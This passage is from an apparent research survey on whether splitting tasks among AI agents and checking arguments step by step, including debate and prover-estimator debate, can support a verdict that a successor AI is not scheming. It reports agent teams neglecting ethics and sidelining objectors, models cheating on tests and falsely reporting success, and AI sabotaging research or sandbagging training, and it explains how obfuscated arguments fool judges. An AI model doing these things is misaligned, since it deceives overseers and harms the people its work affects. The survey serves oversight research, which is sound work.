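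Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to several fresh copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each copy received the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position. The copies answered independently, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other.

If one copy is right with probability *p*, an answer needs a lead of *k* votes, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, the chance of success is:

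```
one step:     1 / (1 + ((1 - p) / p)^k)
s steps:      (chance for one step)^s
```

Suppose each copy is wrong once in 100 moves. Without voting, a million correct moves in a row would be practically impossible. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. On short answers, the actual model was wrong only about once in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

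This works only if the copies make different mistakes. In a trial of 10,000 positions, two separate runs never both got the same position wrong. In the full puzzle, a few positions were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared mistakes by throwing away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because such answers tended to come from confused reasoning.

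The result is strong evidence that dividing a task needn't make errors accumulate. It doesn't show that models can divide a task whose solution nobody knows, since every copy had the strategy in its instructions. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that how widely the method applies depends on whether there are important problems that nobody can break into small enough steps.

### Letting the model choose the pieces

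The book project cut every novel by a fixed rule, but in *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model choose how to divide a text. Their system stores a long text outside the model. The model writes short programs to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other copies of itself. It can look at what they return and then try a different cut.

In one of their tests, the model answers questions about pairs of entries in a long list, so it has to consider nearly every entry alongside every other. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list in the ordinary way, 58 with one layer of helpers, and 76 with three. On a simpler test, in which the model labels the entries and combines the labels, helpers raised the score from 44 to between 56 and 58.

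Dividing the work explains only part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that could write programs but couldn't call helpers, and it scored 44 on the pairs. On a test of finding facts in 1,000 documents, it scored 88, against 91 with helpers. With a different model, Qwen3-Coder, helpers lowered the score on questions about computer code from 66 to 56. But GPT-5 did need helpers on the labelling test, where it scored only 36 without them.

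The model at the top of this system has the question and can reread the text any number of times, unlike a worker with ten minutes and no context. The system therefore resembles a research manager with many assistants more than it resembles HCH, in which no one person sees much of the problem.

### Where teams lose to one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when a team of AI agents does better than one agent with the same total computing budget. It tried nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in four kinds of team. In some teams a coordinator handed out the work and checked it, in others the agents talked among themselves, and in one kind the agents worked separately and their results were simply joined together.

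| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% |
| Work at a command line | 34% | 35% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% |

The table shows only the best kind of team for each task, so it makes teams look better than they usually were. The worst kind of team scored 17% on the Minecraft planning. Across all tasks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was almost exactly zero.

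The records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. In financial analysis, one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows news about regulation, and neither has to wait for the other. In Minecraft, every action changes what a player can do next. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the stone into place. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to build. The researchers measured the two tasks as about equally complex, so complexity doesn't explain why teams nearly doubled the score in financial analysis and lowered it in Minecraft.

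Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop improving results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though office tasks were an exception. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks, and the case for dividing those tasks will weaken. The finding is a rough guide, since their full statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in performance.

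They report that errors grew 17-fold in teams whose agents worked separately, about eightfold in teams whose agents only talked among themselves, and four- to fivefold in teams with a coordinator. These figures measure extra work caused by failures of coordination. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

Other comparisons also found no average advantage for teams of models over a single model. *PACE* (2026) pools results from many studies. In 358 comparisons with one model answering once, teams scored about three percentage points lower on average, or one point lower if every study counts equally. In 360 comparisons with one model answering several times, teams scored five points lower and did better in only 24%. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a planner, an executor and a critic working together. They used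 two to three times as much computing as a single agent and got the same score, 73.9%.

Several agents sometimes do better than one. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), a single model that answered each hard exam question repeatedly got 68.7% right. With similar amounts of computing, agents that debated one another got 70.0%, and a mixture of several models got 71.4%. But all these agents worked on the same question, so the gain came from extra opinions and is weak evidence about splitting a question into parts.

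### What the successful splits have in common

Dividing work has the clearest advantage when the parts are independent. Models can even do worse when given independent jobs together. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), researchers combined several problems that a model had solved three times out of three into one request. Accuracy fell on nearly every set of problems, and a shortage of space for the answers didn't explain the drop. If a developer has 500 unrelated transcripts to label, giving each to a fresh copy of the model is probably a good idea.

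Parts of a task are harder to do when they depend on each other. *ProgramDistill* (2026) asked agents to make several software repairs that had to work together, and performance fell as the number of linked repairs rose. It also fell among runs where the agents had similar amounts to read, so longer texts can't fully explain the drop. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a model can be perfect on every kind of step in isolation and still fail when it has to do them in sequence, because the sequence can put it in situations that the isolated steps never did.

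An easy test for each step also helps. The relay players could check their final answer on Project Euler, but nothing showed them that one line was wrong, so 41 people could build on it. In the Towers of Hanoi, voting caught a bad move before the next copy had to use it.

Somebody also has to know where to divide the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a comparison in which six automatic ways of organising a team almost always lost to one model that answered several times, even though they often cost more than ten times as much. On one task with a lot to read, however, a split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. The same model did the work, so the improvement came from the expert's understanding of the task.

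Models aren't yet good at supplying that understanding. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that models generally have little natural tendency to divide long material well, and that ordinary training doesn't teach it. The researchers had to train a model on examples of good delegation. This weakness is probably fixable for tasks where a trainer can tell good delegation from bad by the final answer.

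Some parts of a job may be impossible to split. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), splitting four tasks into simple choices let very small models match large ones. This didn't work for a fifth task, naming an unfamiliar shape from a description, which small models got right 67% to 89% of the time and the largest models always got right. The other four tasks relied on names like these, so the fifth task made it possible to split them.

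### Do well-behaved parts make a well-behaved whole?

A team can do its job well and still do something that no member would have done alone. Shen and colleagues found that AI consultancies and software teams met business goals better than single agents but kept to ethical standards less well. They checked whether single agents scored higher on ethics only because they refused more often, since a refusal gets a perfect score. When they removed every refusal from the consultancy tasks, more than three-quarters of the gap remained. They also checked whether the AI grader was biased by having people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. These raters also found the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

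The transcripts show how the teams failed to uphold the standards. In the consultancies, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches mostly didn't. Some agents then stopped emailing the colleagues who had objected. In one software team, an agent planned a news recommender test that would have favoured as much misinformation as possible. It asked a second agent to approve the plan, and that agent did so even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

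A better model can remove much of the problem. When Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the teams' disadvantage on ethics nearly disappeared in the consultancies and in a hospital task, but it didn't shrink at all for the news recommender. OpenAI's models showed a gap in only a few scenarios. So a team of aligned agents doesn't necessarily behave worse, but a developer can't assume it will behave equally well.

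In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined the hospital task and the recommender more closely. In the hospital task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but missing a case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program must catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

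No program can do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 have sepsis, so a program must treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treats nobody else, the average cost is $1,445. The agents therefore have to decide how to trade off saving money against saving patients' lives.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers, all copies of the same model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 points with Opus 4.7, and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On the news recommender, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. Good behaviour from one agent, or from a team on a different task, did not reliably predict how a team would behave.

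Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of this on diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. An agent responsible for one module often didn't run the finished program on real data. If it did, and saw that the program missed patients, it was more likely than a lone agent to explain the problem away or leave it to someone else. Developers usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, so each agent was behaving sensibly given its own job.

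To test the explanation, the researchers compared runs in which agents had behaved alike. On average, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Accounting for whether anyone tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to four points, too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the explanation well, although the AI that labelled the transcripts already knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels. On the recommender, the same analysis worked clearly for only one of the five models.

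The researchers then tried several remedies:

- Reviewers who had to approve each programmer's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to think about the safety of the whole system.
- A group chat helped the more capable models somewhat on the hospital task but was unreliable overall.
- A written statement of the safety requirements helped a little. It seems to have made programmers more cautious about their own modules, since they tested the whole program no more often than before.
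- A safety lead, meaning one programmer with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file, helped more.
- A safety lead together with the written statement worked best, and usually brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

Meyerson and colleagues hope that tiny tasks will make AI safer, because each agent has little influence and people can easily inspect its work. That is plausible for dangers that show up in a single step. In the hospital task, though, the danger appeared only when somebody ran the modules together. The best remedy was to give one agent a view of the whole, but factored cognition is supposed to work without anyone having that view.

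The safety lead also had a clear target, because it could run the program on patients whose diagnoses were known and count how many the program missed. A safety lead for a successor AI would have the same authority but could not count failures this way.

### What this suggests for the example tree

None of these experiments directly tested the leaves of the example tree. The table lists the closest evidence for each leaf and the result that evidence makes most likely.

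| Leaf | Closest evidence | Likely result of dividing it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that every rule has an example | Independent jobs do better apart | Good |
| Decide what to do when a request would hurt someone else | Agents with narrow roles overlooked ethics | Poor, unless somebody compares the decisions |
| Write a program that generates conversations | Teams were slightly worse at fixing software | Little gain over one capable agent |
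| Judge whether the conversations cover what matters | Themes vanished from book summaries | Poor, because no single conversation shows what is missing |
| Run the training job | Towers of Hanoi | Good, if the plan is fixed and each step has a check |
| Choose between a helpful and a cautious version | The hospital task | Risky, unless somebody is responsible for the choice |
| Count answers that match the key | Labelling and combining entries in a long list | Good |
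| Say whether one transcript shows a lie or a mistake | The proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* | Unreliable without the wider context |
| Recompute the statistics | Nested arithmetic | Good |
| Say how much tests reveal about behaviour in use | None with a known answer | Unknown |
| Calculate the overall probability | Planning in Minecraft | Little gain, because each step needs the last |
| Work out how the results depend on one another | Questions about pairs of entries | Good for links that people can describe in advance, otherwise unknown |

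The evidence is thinnest for the two leaves that are hard to supervise. The test with pairs is encouraging when a developer can list what to look for, such as two experiments that used the same model, because copies of an AI can then compare every pair. The copies are less likely to find an assumption that two experiments share but neither report mentions.

### Why known answers make splitting look easier

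Researchers need a known answer to measure whether splitting works, so nearly all the evidence comes from tasks that have one. The answer usually helps them do the task as well as score it. Before attempting the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues compared models on thousands of positions for which they knew the right move. They used the results to choose a model and work out how many votes they needed. An expert who designs a split can likewise try it, check the score and change how the task is divided.

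The developer could still try ten different splits for a leaf such as judging what good behaviour under test reveals. But it could choose among them only by asking which verdict looks most convincing, and the split was meant to improve people's judgement on that question.

Voting has a similar weakness because it favors the most common answer. Meyerson and colleagues say that their method requires steps on which no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose each worker has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, and all who get it wrong make the same mistake. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, their formula gives the right answer a 23% chance, so asking more workers makes the result worse. The next failed test would expose the mistake on a puzzle, but nobody would have a reason to look for it on a hard-to-supervise task.

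## Whether checking one step at a time catches false claims

With factored evaluation, one capable AI could write the whole argument that a successor is safe, and many people would each judge one step. Ought tested this kind of checking with human participants in a 2020 experiment on film reviews.

### One step per judge

An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, even if the claim was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

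The judges hadn't read the review and saw only one step at a time. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each argument came in three versions: the bare claim (depth zero), the claim with quotations (depth one), and the claim with subclaims that each had their own quotations (depth two). Depth-two arguments averaged about four steps.

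At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their ratings by choosing a percentile and a threshold. For example, if four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step passes if that is above the threshold. A claim was accepted only if every step passed.

| Version | Precision: accepted claims that were true | Recall: true claims that were accepted | Accuracy: all claims sorted correctly |
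|---|---|---|---|
| Depth zero | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth one | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth two | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The precision of 0.91 rests on only 11 accepted claims, ten of them true. Ought also chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.80. At depth two, the best choice was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%, which meant that a single sceptical judge could get almost any claim rejected. Precision fell to 0.60 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and also with the median and a threshold of 75%. Accepting every claim would have given a precision of 0.49.

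The method did find some of the bad steps. Nine of the false claims had a step that scored below 25% at the 25th percentile, compared with one of the true claims. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought couldn't show that depth two worked better than depth one. That comparison matters because people hope factored evaluation will let them check bigger arguments by using deeper trees.

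### Evidence that isn't there

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, which let through nine false claims. In eight of them, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing.

One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. It had four subclaims, slightly shortened here:

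- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Together these seem to establish the claim, but they leave out what the reviewer was excited to see spread, which was the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in the review stated what the argument had left out.

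Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", meaning to insult them as immature people in their twenties. One of them had graduated from college. The clues to their age were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 of them.

Ought proposed letting the second expert write explanations as well as quote, which would probably have rescued the claim about China. Explanations would help less when nobody has noticed that something is missing. Judging whether a list of parts is complete is harder than judging whether each part is correct. For example, a safety argument might list honest answers about medicine, law and finance, and conclude that the successor is honest. Even if each answer is genuine, a judge still has to notice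 that no test gave the successor a reason to lie.

The same settings also rejected 12 true claims. For six of them, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree to capture. For example, a review can show that a film is inventive by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using that word, and no short quotation would show this.

### The arithmetic of the weakest link

Rejecting a claim when any step fails is a sensible rule for four steps. It becomes a problem for long arguments, because judges sometimes reject good steps too. Suppose a sound argument has 200 steps and a judge wrongly rejects a good step 1% of the time:

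```
chance that all 200 steps pass:       0.99^200      = about 13%
chance of rejecting a sound argument: 1 - 0.99^200  = about 87%
```

Asking five judges about each step and following the majority nearly removes the problem, as long as their errors are independent. A good step then fails only if at least three of the five are wrong:

```
one step:   10 × 0.01^3 × 0.99^2 + 5 × 0.01^4 × 0.99 + 0.01^5  = about 0.00001
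200 steps:  about 0.2%
```

Judges often make the same mistake, though. Suppose one good step in 1,000 is worded in a way that misleads every judge. That is only a tenth of the original error rate, but adding more judges won't remove it.

| Steps | One judge per step | Five independent judges | Five judges who are all misled by one step in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.02% | 2% |
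| 200 | 87% | 0.2% | 18% |

The table counts only sound arguments that get rejected. Voting favours the most common answer, so it can also let more false arguments through. A subtle flaw, such as missing evidence, might get past each judge 60% of the time. A majority vote of five judges would then miss it 68% of the time.

The checking also takes a lot of work. Five judgements on each of 200 steps is 1,000 judgements per argument, and a developer training a model would need verdicts on many thousands of arguments.

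### Checking only the disputed step

Debate is a way to avoid checking most of the steps. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a person. The systems take turns making short statements, and the person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One system wins exactly as much as the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

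*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates checking one step at a time with a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the change and a second reviews it. The reviewer says that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first AI traces through the function to show that the result is right. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, where the function relies on a library (code written by somebody else). The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version in a minute, without having read the program.

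If each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, eight rounds are enough to narrow a 200-step argument to one step, and 20 rounds are enough for a million steps. The person judges only that step, so a 1% error rate per step leaves a 1% chance of error, compared with an 87% chance of at least one error if they judged all 200.

This hope has some mathematical support. Irving and colleagues showed that, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with little computing power could use debate to settle problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw in a false argument, which real debaters can't always do.

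### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions in which people played both sides. At first, the dishonest side won by being evasive or by changing what its words meant halfway through. One of the remedies the researchers found was to let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent who didn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute. An opponent who shifted the meaning of a word would then contradict the copy.

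They found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know that this one does. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it has none, and splits the claim in two:

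1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which, because knowing would help to factor the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range in two again. The debate ends at one small range of numbers, which almost certainly contains no factor. The judge checks that range, finds nothing wrong and sides with the dishonest debater.

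Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They were more worried that obfuscated arguments could be built for every physics question they had studied. To build one, someone repeatedly asserts subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. Someone who defends a wrong answer with ten such subclaims will have made about five false ones, without knowing which.

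Suppose a debater wants to argue that the successor can't tell when it is being tested. They could claim that it behaves the same in short and long conversations, that it rarely mentions tests in its reasoning, and that its behaviour didn't change when the scenarios were reworded. Each subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and checking any one of them could take weeks.

An honest argument and a dishonest one can look the same to the judge. Both may be long, one mistake could ruin either, and in each case the other side will insist that there is a mistake somewhere. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will nearly every step in the dishonest one. If a dishonest argument has 200 steps and one is flawed, a judge who checks 20 at random will find the flaw only 10% of the time.

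Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find the flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. They believe people can't justify many important decisions with either kind of argument. An expert may be right to feel 90% sure of something but be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check, because the confidence comes from years of seeing similar cases.

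### Making one side say how sure it is

An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscation by having the debater write out the full argument in a form that people could check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. The group's 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, still searches down a single path but changes what the second debater has to do.

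1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true. It doesn't have to find the flaw.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the subclaim directly.

The prover gains reward when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors and loses reward when it gets the direction wrong. The larger the error, the larger the reward. In every round except the last, the protocol looks for errors by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with its probabilities for the parts of that claim. In the last round, it uses the person's judgement instead.

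To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose the prover divides the possible values of RSA-2048's smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that all ten are empty. The estimator knows that exactly one claim is false but not which one, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true and the overall claim no chance. The prover now has to say which of these figures is wrong. If it picks a range and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the range is empty and loses 0.9 when it isn't:

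```
average reward = 0.9 × 0.1 - 0.1 × 0.9 = 0
```

A prover that doesn't know where its own flaw is can't profit from hiding it.

A dishonest estimator can use the same defence to reject a correct proof. Suppose all ten steps of a proof are correct. The estimator can again give each step a 90% chance of being correct, as if exactly one were wrong, and give the whole proof no chance of being correct. The prover can point to any step and win 0.1, which is a tiny penalty for an estimator that is completely wrong about the proof.

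Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the honest argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. They measure stability with a number, ρ. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most some amount, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ times that amount, so a low ρ is better.

In their example, two-thirds of published studies find a drug effective. If there are 12 studies, eight are in favour and four against, so two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. An estimator would therefore have to be off by 25 percentage points on each favourable study to deny the conclusion completely, so ρ is 4. A proof with 12 steps fails if any one step is wrong, so an estimator would only have to be off by about eight points on each step to deny its conclusion completely, and ρ is 12.

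The main theorem compares what provers can earn, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument:

```
honest prover with a stable argument:     at least  1 / ρ^(d+1)
prover that is right a fraction c of the
time, against a good enough estimator:    at most   c / ρ^(d+1) + a small margin
```

So a prover has to be right nearly all the time to get the highest reward. With three levels, the honest reward is at least 1/256 for arguments like the drug studies and at least 1/20,736 for arguments like the proof. When the reward is smaller, training needs many more debates before honesty has a visible effect on the scores.

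The second line holds even if the prover's argument is unstable and full of obfuscation, and the estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. If no stable argument exists, people may therefore have to reject a true claim, but this doesn't help a false claim win. When judging a successor, rejecting a true safety claim is better than accepting a false one, although a developer whose sound safety arguments keep losing may stop using the method.

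These results depend on several conditions:

- An honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim it makes, and not only to the main question.
- People judge the final subclaims correctly. The theorem treats their judgement as the truth.
- Each claim splits into only a few subclaims at a time, because the bound on the estimator's computing cost grows about eightfold with each one added.
- Training finds the good estimator. The proof shows that one exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one needs the true answers.

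Genuine stability can also be hard to achieve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supporting each claim with many pieces of independent evidence and taking a vote, as with the drug studies. This is safe only if the evidence is independent, which the protocol doesn't check. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a short note by an independent writer, points out that if all the evidence rests on one mistaken assumption, the vote fails as often with a thousand pieces as with one.

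The first attempt to train models this way had little success. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reading-comprehension questions and Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, while a stronger model stood in for the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% throughout training, and its prover mostly lost. Provers often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, and don't consider the theory refuted. That may be right, but models this small are a poor test of it, and they failed before obfuscation could become a problem.

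### When a weak judge has a strong critic

Debate did better in a simpler form. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges answers from more capable models to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the problem and the answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. In one condition, the model that wrote the answer also argued for it. In the other, a critic also took part and could agree or disagree, and neither model had to defend a position it thought was wrong.

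When scoring the judges, the researchers gave correct and incorrect answers equal weight, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also looked at how often judges worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Points gained from the critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
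| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | -0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used simpler instructions. Where the critic helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers, which is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones if the verdicts are used for training.

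Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tried to verify the critic's objection. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said without checking it. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. It suggests that developers could test for both differences before relying on a critic.

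The critic's first statement produced the whole gain, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. These results therefore support getting a good second opinion more than they support narrowing a dispute down to one step. They also don't test obfuscation, because the critics weren't trying to mislead anyone. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that the benefit carries over to fuzzier tasks.

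### When the person makes a mistake in the check

The theory of debate usually assumes that the final check is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering its questions. In the paper's version, the prover is a single AI and the verifier is a person who may make mistakes when checking.

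Suppose an AI has written a conference schedule and claims that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker having two talks at once, then picks requirements at random and checks the schedule against the records. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule, but the organiser also has to decide how many checks must pass before accepting it.

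With 100 requirements and one hidden conflict, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on it. If the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time, the chance of catching the conflict could be as low as 0.9% per check. To get the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%, the organiser needs 332 passes in a row:

```
0.991^332 = about 0.05
```

Checking one step at a time takes 332 checks, which is more work than reading the whole list. Checking all 100 requirements twice takes 200 checks, and an organiser who gets one check in ten wrong would miss a single conflict about 1% of the time, if their mistakes are independent. The same organiser will make many mistakes in 332 checks, any of which might lead them to reject a good schedule.

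Small checks work much better when an error affects many of them. One such case is multiplying two large tables of numbers, called matrices. A well-known test multiplies both the original tables and the claimed answer by a random column of numbers and compares the results. If the answer is wrong anywhere, each test has at least a 50% chance of exposing it. Zhang and colleagues compare a person doing five of these tests with a person redoing the whole multiplication, with the same total effort:

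| Method | Risk of accepting a wrong answer, at most | Chance of accepting a right answer, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Here the five small tests meet the researchers' targets, a risk of at most 5% and a chance of at least 90%, but the full multiplication doesn't. No one has yet done either job for the study, and the figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each one is. When the researchers assumed that the full multiplication was half as demanding, it met both targets too.

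This fits what Barnes and Christiano said about robust arguments. Step-by-step checking works well when a false claim produces many visible faults, and poorly when everything depends on finding one. A single hidden condition under which the successor behaves badly is more like the schedule conflict than the multiplication error.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations, without the random checks from the theory, in which a weaker AI took the person's place and questioned a stronger one. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers without a change, and 67% of the right ones. On a much harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, Haiku accepted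 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model.

### From answer keys to a successor

For claims with known answers, these experiments show that checking steps can expose some false claims and that a good critic can help a weaker judge. They don't show that either method is reliable enough to decide something important on its own. None tested a claim about whether an AI system was aligned, and none had people judge arguments from a capable model that training had made good at winning debates.

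*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show to rely on debate. Its example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would train the AI through debate to be honest and keep training it while it works. The argument depends on a debate protocol that defeats obfuscation, people who usually judge the final questions correctly, and evidence that the AI isn't holding back. An AI could avoid certain strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. They don't think debate can support a strong argument for alignment today.

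Even if everything worked, the guarantee would only limit how often the AI gives wrong answers. That is useful when an AI answers thousands of research questions, because the company can tolerate a few bad results and correct them later. But the verdict on a successor is a single answer, and the company may not be able to correct it. Buhl and colleagues also leave out questions that involve value judgements, such as the leaf of the example tree that asks people to choose between a more helpful successor and a more cautious one.

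A person still has to judge the remaining subclaims that are not broken down further. In a dispute about a transcript, the last question might be whether a certain sentence appeared in the training data, which anyone with access can look up. But a dispute about what good behaviour under test reveals might depend on whether two situations are similar enough, and people may share a mistaken intuition about that. The side that agreed with the mistake would then win the debate, and a prover that knew about the mistake could choose its subclaims so that the argument ended on that question.

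## Whether correct parts add up to a justified verdict on the successor

Even if every study of the successor is honest and competent, and its write-up states the right amount of doubt, somebody still has to combine the studies into a single verdict on the successor, and that verdict can be badly wrong.

### A verdict for each successor

Bowkis and colleagues call the verdict on the successor the overall safety assessment. It estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence that Agent N and the human researchers have gathered. It could be a long formal argument, a risk report or one person's opinion. The developer wants it to show a low risk, but also to be calibrated, so that if 100 successors are each given a 1% risk, about one of them is scheming.

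Agent N+1 will help to assess Agent N+2, so the assessment of Agent N+1 also has to include an estimate of how well people will be able to judge its research. If Agent N+1 is scheming and the assessment misses it, Agent N+1 could sabotage all the later assessments. Small risks also add up over many successors. If each of 20 successors has an independent 1% chance of being an undetected schemer, the chance that at least one of them is an undetected schemer is about 18%.

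Bowkis and colleagues ask how a developer could become wrongly confident even if the AIs doing the research aren't scheming. Sometimes a study is faulty, and AI models still produce plenty of faulty work. The paper cites tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But a verdict can also fail when every study is correct, if whoever combines the studies misjudges how they depend on one another.

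### Ten passes and one assumption

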